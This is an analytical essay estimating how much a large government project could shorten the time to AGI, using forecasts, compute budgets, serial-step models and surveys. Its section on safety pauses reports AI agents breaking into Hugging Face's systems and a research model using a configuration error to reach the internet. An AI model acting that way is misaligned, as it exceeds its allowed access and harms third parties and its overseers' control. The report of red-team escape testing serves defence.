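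Forecasts from trends can go wrong within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of tasks the model can complete without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its authors had predicted that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, Astra's was already about 30 minutes.

### No agreed finishing line

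Even a perfect forecast of a model's scores would not give a date for AGI unless people agreed on what score counts as AGI. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI puts the recent rate at about 14 points a year. At that rate, AGI would arrive less than a year after Astra if it corresponds to 180 points, and about five years after if it corresponds to 240. The index does not show which threshold is closer to the truth, and the models that lead it still failed Epoch AI's trial of real tasks from its own office.

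The atomic bomb's designers could estimate how much uranium they needed, an amount called the critical mass. Frisch and Peierls's first estimate was far too low, but they had derived it from physics, and later experiments could correct it. AI developers know fairly well how fast their inputs, such as computing power, are growing, but they have no way to calculate how much AGI would require.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, support both sides. People can solve all of its environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI model scored 0.5% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness. This progress counts against the view that current methods cannot cope with new kinds of problem. But it does little to establish the production function, because forecasters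 cannot extend a trend from a score near zero. The foundation also does not claim that Astra is AGI, so even a perfect score would not settle whether a model is AGI.

### A theory of how networks learn

Researchers have made more progress on explaining neural networks than the critics imply. Simon and colleagues argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, and propose calling it "learning mechanics". They compare it to physics, where people often found a simple law by measurement and explained it later.

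One of their examples concerns the size of the steps that a network takes in training. The error can be pictured as a valley, with the best parameters at the bottom. If the valley has curvature λ and the step size is η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is 1.5, the network overshoots the bottom but halves its distance from it with each step. When ηλ is 2.1, the distance grows by 10% with each step, so the network never settles. The network can therefore settle only if the curvature is below 2/η. In experiments with a simple form of training, the curvature rises until it is close to this limit and then stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising and can predict the network's path quite closely, but they cannot yet explain why it rises, except in very simple networks.

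Some of this work already saves money. Engineers have to choose many settings before they train a model, and they cannot afford to run the largest training job 20 times to find the best ones. Theory now helps them find good settings on small models and use those settings on large ones.

The theory is still far from explaining a large language model. Simon and colleagues write that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science", which is close to Thórisson's complaint. They list ten open questions, including what determines the constants in a scaling law and what structure networks exploit in natural data. They expect the theory to answer these questions within the next decade, a longer period than the eight years Levin and Maas allow for a sprint.

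A finished theory of this kind would also explain less than Thórisson wants. Simon and colleagues compare their work to physics, the study of a trained model's internal parts to biology, and the study of its abilities and goals to psychology, which they place furthest from their own work. Engineers might learn exactly why training works without knowing when a model has become generally intelligent.

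### What the spread of forecasts shows

If people knew the production function for AGI, their forecasts would roughly agree. The Manhattan Project's leaders misjudged their finishing date by only about a year.

Forecasts about AI differ much more. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave median dates from 2028 to 2030 for an automated coder, roughly a system that could replace the programmers at a leading AI company. That spring, a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%.

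Much of this gap comes from the definitions. An automated coder has to do one job, while the institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both forecasts could be right if AI automated programming about 20 years before it met the institute's standard. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that unlikely, because they expect automated coders to speed up the rest of AI research.

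Forecasts of AGI itself also vary, so definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Early in 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* took the trend in METR's data as a sign that AGI was about three years away, although it predicted that the trend would slow in 2026 or 2027. That is about two decades earlier than the experts' median. The author and the experts had access to much the same public results, so they disagree largely about how to get from those results to AGI, a question the missing production function would settle.

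### How far AGI research meets the two conditions

The list of sub-problems is still mostly missing. Researchers can describe the goal much better than they could in 2020, and they can name several obstacles, such as the lack of lasting memory. But they cannot show that a system which overcame those obstacles would be AGI, and they usually cannot estimate what a proposed solution will achieve before they try it. This judgement deserves only moderate confidence, because companies keep their best research secret and one may have a more complete plan than it has published.

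The production function is partly known. Developers can predict a model's error on text fairly accurately, and can predict its performance on easily checked tasks for perhaps a year ahead, though recent progress has exceeded some of those predictions. They cannot say what it would take to reach AGI. Even Epoch AI, which relies heavily on scaling trends for its own forecasts, agrees.

An unfinished theory does not by itself rule out a sprint. If current methods are enough, developers could reach AGI by continuing to improve their models, and learn only afterwards how much it took. If LeCun or Marcus is right that current methods lack a necessary component, the trends will level off at a point nobody can predict. The US government could plan its 2027 spending on the present evidence, but it could not reliably tell Congress when the project would finish.

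## How much time extra resources could save

A government can estimate how much sooner a large project would reach AGI than companies would, even if it can't predict when AGI will arrive. The most detailed attempt is Berg and Ho's calculation for Epoch AI, but it estimates only the gain in computing power, not how that gain would affect progress towards AGI.

### From a budget to a training run

Berg and Ho start with $244 billion a year for three years, the equivalent of NASA's share of GDP at the height of Apollo. They keep back a fifth for costs other than hardware and spend the rest on chips. In the first year each dollar buys a rated speed of 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and they expect that figure to rise by 30% a year. They also assume that engineers will train the model with 8-bit numbers, which chips process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers behind the rated speed. A 100-day run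 at 40% utilisation then comes to

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Their second estimate is based on chips instead of dollars. From Nvidia's sales and the American share of the world's AI hardware, they project a national stock equivalent to 27 million H100 chips, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That looks too high, because an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. With the same utilisation and 8-bit numbers as before, the total would be about 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027 is still reasonable, since it is close to this corrected total.

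The electricity estimate is less reliable. A server with eight H100s needs 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million chips would draw about 38 gigawatts, including 10% for cooling and other overheads. Berg and Ho estimate only 7.4 gigawatts. They expect chips to become 40% more efficient each year, but that alone would take nearly five years to bring 38 gigawatts down to 7.4. Their estimate seems to work only if they also multiplied the power by the 40% utilisation. But a chip that achieves 40% of its rated speed uses much more than 40% of its rated power, because it also draws electricity while it moves data or waits for it. Without the utilisation adjustment, the project would need up to 18.5 gigawatts.

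In September 2026, Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 0.95 gigawatts. If the power of the largest site tripled every year, it would reach 7.4 gigawatts in mid-2028 and 18.5 in mid-2029. Berg and Ho treat a single site as the worst case, since a project could split the run between several sites. Electricity therefore doesn't rule out the run, but it does make the end of 2027 look too early.

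The two-year gain also depends on when the project starts. The largest model when Berg and Ho wrote was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, which had used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training runs grow fourfold a year from there, they will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about August 2029, 20 months after the date Berg and Ho give for a national project. But Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending starting in 2025. If the same plan started in January 2027, it would finish at the end of 2029, slightly later than the ordinary trend. A new project would have better chips and could aim for a larger training run, but the two-year estimate would not directly apply to it.

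Pooling the companies' chips accounts for about half of the two-year gain. At fourfold growth a year, the largest developer would need 12 to 14 months to achieve the same four- to fivefold increase alone.

### Two years of compute and one year of AGI

Progress towards AGI depends on effective compute, which combines computing power with the gains from better algorithms. Effective compute is hard to measure because someone has to decide when two very different models perform equally well. METR (2025) proposed leaving that judgement to a panel of experts.

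If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. A 16-fold jump in compute is then worth two years of growth in chips but much less growth in effective compute:

time saved = ln 16 / ln (4 × 3) = 2.77 / 2.48 ≈ 1.1 years

The companies would need less than two years to make up the difference because their algorithms would also be improving. The calculation assumes that AGI arrives at a fixed level of effective compute, and that gains from algorithms are as useful as equal gains from chips. It also assumes that the project gets its whole jump at the start and growth then continues at the old rate.

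*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year. At ten times a year, effective compute would grow 40-fold a year, and the same jump in chips would save only nine months. Faster algorithmic progress brings AGI closer, but it also means that a one-off purchase of chips saves less time.

A project that also changed the rate of progress could save more time, or less. The table assumes that AGI is five years away if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so AGI would need about 250,000 times as much effective compute as today's models.

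| What the project changes | Years to AGI | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| One-off 16-fold jump in compute | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| No jump, but compute grows 8 times a year instead of 4 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Jump, and algorithms improve 6 times a year instead of 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Jump, with both faster rates | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Jump, but secrecy slows algorithms to 2 times a year | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The first two rows give the same result because a project whose compute grows eightfold a year also ends up with about 16 times the compute it would otherwise have had. The last row shows that a merger could easily lose most of its gains from pooling chips if it disrupts research.

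Two years of compute would bring two years of progress only if compute were the sole bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for initial training have improved by 2.5 times a year on the largest models and only 1.5 times on small ones, which suggests that some methods help only at scale. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, after which they don't help without more compute.

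If researchers already had a large stock of such ideas, capability would grow with the square of compute. Fourfold annual growth in compute would raise capability 16-fold a year, and a single 16-fold jump in compute would raise it 256-fold, the same gain as two years of that growth. But such a stock probably does not exist, since researchers have little reason to invent methods that nobody can afford to run.

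### Steps that have to wait

These calculations treat research as if every part of it moved faster with more resources. A simple formula separates the part that does from the part that doesn't:

T = T₀ × [s + (1 − s) / Nᵏ]

- T₀ is the time the work would take with ordinary resources, and T is the time it takes with more.
- s is the serial share, the part of T₀ that consists of steps which must wait for earlier ones.
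- N is the multiple of ordinary resources.
- k measures how much of the extra effort survives duplication. With ten times the resources, the divisible work goes ten times as fast if k is 1, but only 3.2 times as fast if k is 0.5.

When k is 1, this is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program would run with extra processors. The table shows how many years ten years of work would take with extra resources.

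| | s = 0.1 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10, k = 0.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| N = 10, k = 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| N = 100, k = 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Unlimited resources | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

With ten times the resources and k at 0.5, the project would take at least a fifth less time if the serial share is no more than about 70%. A fifth is the minimum for a sharp shortening. To match the Manhattan Project's three and a half years, the serial share would have to be about 5%, or 28% with a hundred times the resources. Nobody has measured the serial share for AGI, and people who disagree about whether a sprint would work may be disagreeing about this number.

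Nor does anyone seem to have published an estimate of k for AGI research. The closest thing is an exponent in the economist Charles Jones's model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

rate of improvement = Lᵏ × A¹⁻ᵝ

Here L is the amount of research labour, A is the level algorithms have reached, and β measures how much harder new ideas become as the field advances. (Economists usually write λ for the exponent on L.) If labour is constant over time, N times as many researchers reach any given level Nᵏ times as fast, so the exponent on L has the same effect as k in the serial formula.

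Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the ratio k/β, not k itself. They put the ratio at about 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. That ratio fits a field in which duplication wastes a great deal of effort but ideas get harder slowly (k = 0.5, β = 0.5), where ten times as many researchers would work 3.2 times as fast. It fits equally well if there is no duplication and ideas get harder quickly (k = 1, β = 1), in which case they would work ten times as fast.

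The serial formula also overstates how much time a state project could save, because it holds the companies' resources constant. Companies that triple their resources every year will have ten times as much after 2.1 years. A project that starts with ten times their resources and grows at the same rate is always 2.1 years ahead of them in resources, so it cannot get more than 2.1 years ahead in results, even with no serial steps. For a project that starts with a hundred times their resources, the limit is 4.2 years. The larger savings in the table are possible only if private growth stops, for example because investors refuse to pay for the next round of data centres.

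### Whether chips can stand in for researchers

A government can buy chips faster than it can train experts, so much depends on how well one replaces the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input sets the limit. If researchers (L) and chips for experiments (E) start out equally important, a standard formula is

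research effort = (½Lʳ + ½Eʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

With a hundred times as many chips and no extra researchers, research effort grows 30-fold if σ, which measures how easily chips can substitute for researchers, is 2, but less than twofold if σ is 0.5. An enormous computing project would be justified in the first case and mostly a waste in the second.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the records of four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Their main model suggests that compute and researchers are strong substitutes. But compute may remain a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments as large as the leading models, because those experiments need more chips as the models grow. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. For better evidence, they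 suggest that companies could randomly vary the staff and compute they give research teams, or ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of what companies spent on training models, so most of the money went on things a government can buy in quantity. This suggests that AI research largely meets the condition Levin and Maas call capital intensiveness. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) goes further and models cheaper computing as the main cause of progress in AI.

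But most of that computing power does not go into the final training run. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and other training that did not lead directly to a released model. A 100-day run on all the pooled chips would take 27% of a year's computing. If the project, like OpenAI, used only about 10% for the final run, the run could last only about 36 days. It would then be little more than a third as large, which would shorten the project's lead by about five months at twelvefold annual growth.

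### Trial runs and slow tests

Levin and Maas also expect money to save more time when teams can try several approaches at once and quickly learn which work. Research on small models meets both conditions. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and anyone with a few chips can test an idea in minutes. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. It implies about 5,600 hours in total, or less than three years' work for one person. Most of that time went on ideas that failed, and a crash programme could have many teams test such ideas at once instead of waiting for one team to work through them.

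Large models allow much less of this. Engineers usually do trial runs of increasing size before a very large one, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Berg and Ho acknowledge that these runs take time, and think they may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed much more human effort than expected. If engineers increase the size by no more than ten times at each step, they need three runs to get from Grok 3 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Three runs of 100 days, with two months after each of the first two to work out what went wrong, would take 14 months. Money can shorten the smaller runs, since a bigger cluster finishes them sooner. It can shorten the diagnosis less, because that depends on a few people who understand the system.

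Some abilities also take real time to test. A developer cannot find out in a week whether a system can manage a year-long project, unless the system works much faster than people and nobody else has to respond to it. Lasting memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero in the tests by Hendrycks and his colleagues, may also be slow to test. To confirm that a system can learn from months of experience, developers have to give it those months or a convincing simulation of them.

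### AI systems that do research

The shortage of researchers may matter less if AI systems can do their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. Each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

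OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to $150,000, about what many companies pay an engineer.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better models could speed up research enough to make progress accelerate, even with no growth in staff or chips. They measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and estimate that a one-point gain requires algorithms to become roughly 15% more efficient. If a model that is one point better also raises research effort by 15%, researchers will find the next gain as quickly as the last. With a larger increase, each gain will come sooner than the one before.

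They think the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

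The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. It is based on threefold algorithmic progress a year. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough to start an acceleration. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

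Other evidence suggests that extra resources would save less time. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 NanoGPT record, and they made only small contributions. An AI system may also speed up only one part of the work. If training consists of two processes that cost the same and must both run, making one of them free only halves the cost. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. A longer delay makes any feedback build up more slowly.

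AI systems that can do research would make it more capital-intensive, because a government that could not hire 10,000 more experts could buy the chips to run 10,000 more copies of a model. This would raise N in the serial formula but may do little for k, since copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas. The serial share would fall for steps that consist of thinking and writing code, but AI would not shorten an experiment that has to run for a month. AI systems therefore increase the number of workers more clearly than the surface area of the problem. They would also increase the surface area if they could work out how to divide general intelligence into separate problems, but OpenAI still relies on people to set its research priorities.

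Companies also have these AI systems, so a state project benefits only if it has more chips to run them on. If the systems greatly speed up research, a one-off purchase of chips will save less time. In a 2025 survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate forecasts) gave 8%. At three times the present growth rate, a 16-fold jump in compute would save less than five months.

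### Pauses for safety and security

In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training for reasons unrelated to money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to a July incident in which the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical under its own rules. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the pause. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

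Another pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It is unclear whether Anthropic has lifted all of these restrictions.

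Eleven days is short compared with a saving of 1.1 years, and OpenAI's use of agents to test its defences suggests that extra resources can shorten a pause. But METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, had not verified that its fixes worked. If the fixes did not work, resuming quickly could lead to a longer pause later.

A state project would probably need such pauses too, and they would come closer together, because dangerous abilities appear when models reach a certain level and a sprint gets through the levels faster. If the country had merged its laboratories into one project, each pause would also stop most of its leading research, whereas other American companies could carry on when OpenAI stopped. The project's leaders could decide not to pause, but they would then be saving time by accepting more risk as well as by spending more money.

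### What researchers expected from $100 billion a year

In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference for AGI researchers. Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass for a human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing humans. They then estimated how these dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year.

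AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that assuming $100 billion in extra funding moved respondents' forecasts by only a few years. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040, 31 years after the survey, so a few years is well under a fifth of the wait. Some forms mistakenly said $1 billion instead of $100 billion, which may have made the effect look smaller.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that many respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. Several expected massive funding to slow research down, because scholars would turn to raising and administering money. Several also preferred modest grants for many groups to a "Manhattan Project" devoted to one approach, and cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning. Goertzel and colleagues think these doubts about funding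 were probably sincere, since the respondents would have benefited from the money.

The survey shows how specialists saw the field before neural networks became dominant, and it is weak evidence about 2026. Most of today's leading systems came from the kind of expensive computing that the respondents thought would matter least. Even so, their answers fit Levin and Maas's argument quite well, because they believed the theory was missing and therefore expected money to achieve little.

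*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Respondents to one question estimated how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of one input: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on datasets, funding, or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. They expected progress to have been substantially slower in every case, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

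The answers varied widely, and so many people chose 0% or 100% that some may have misread the question. The question also concerned a cut in resources, and the loss from halving a budget may be much larger than the gain from doubling it. No later survey of AI researchers seems to cover how much sooner AGI would arrive if a government multiplied the present budget by ten.
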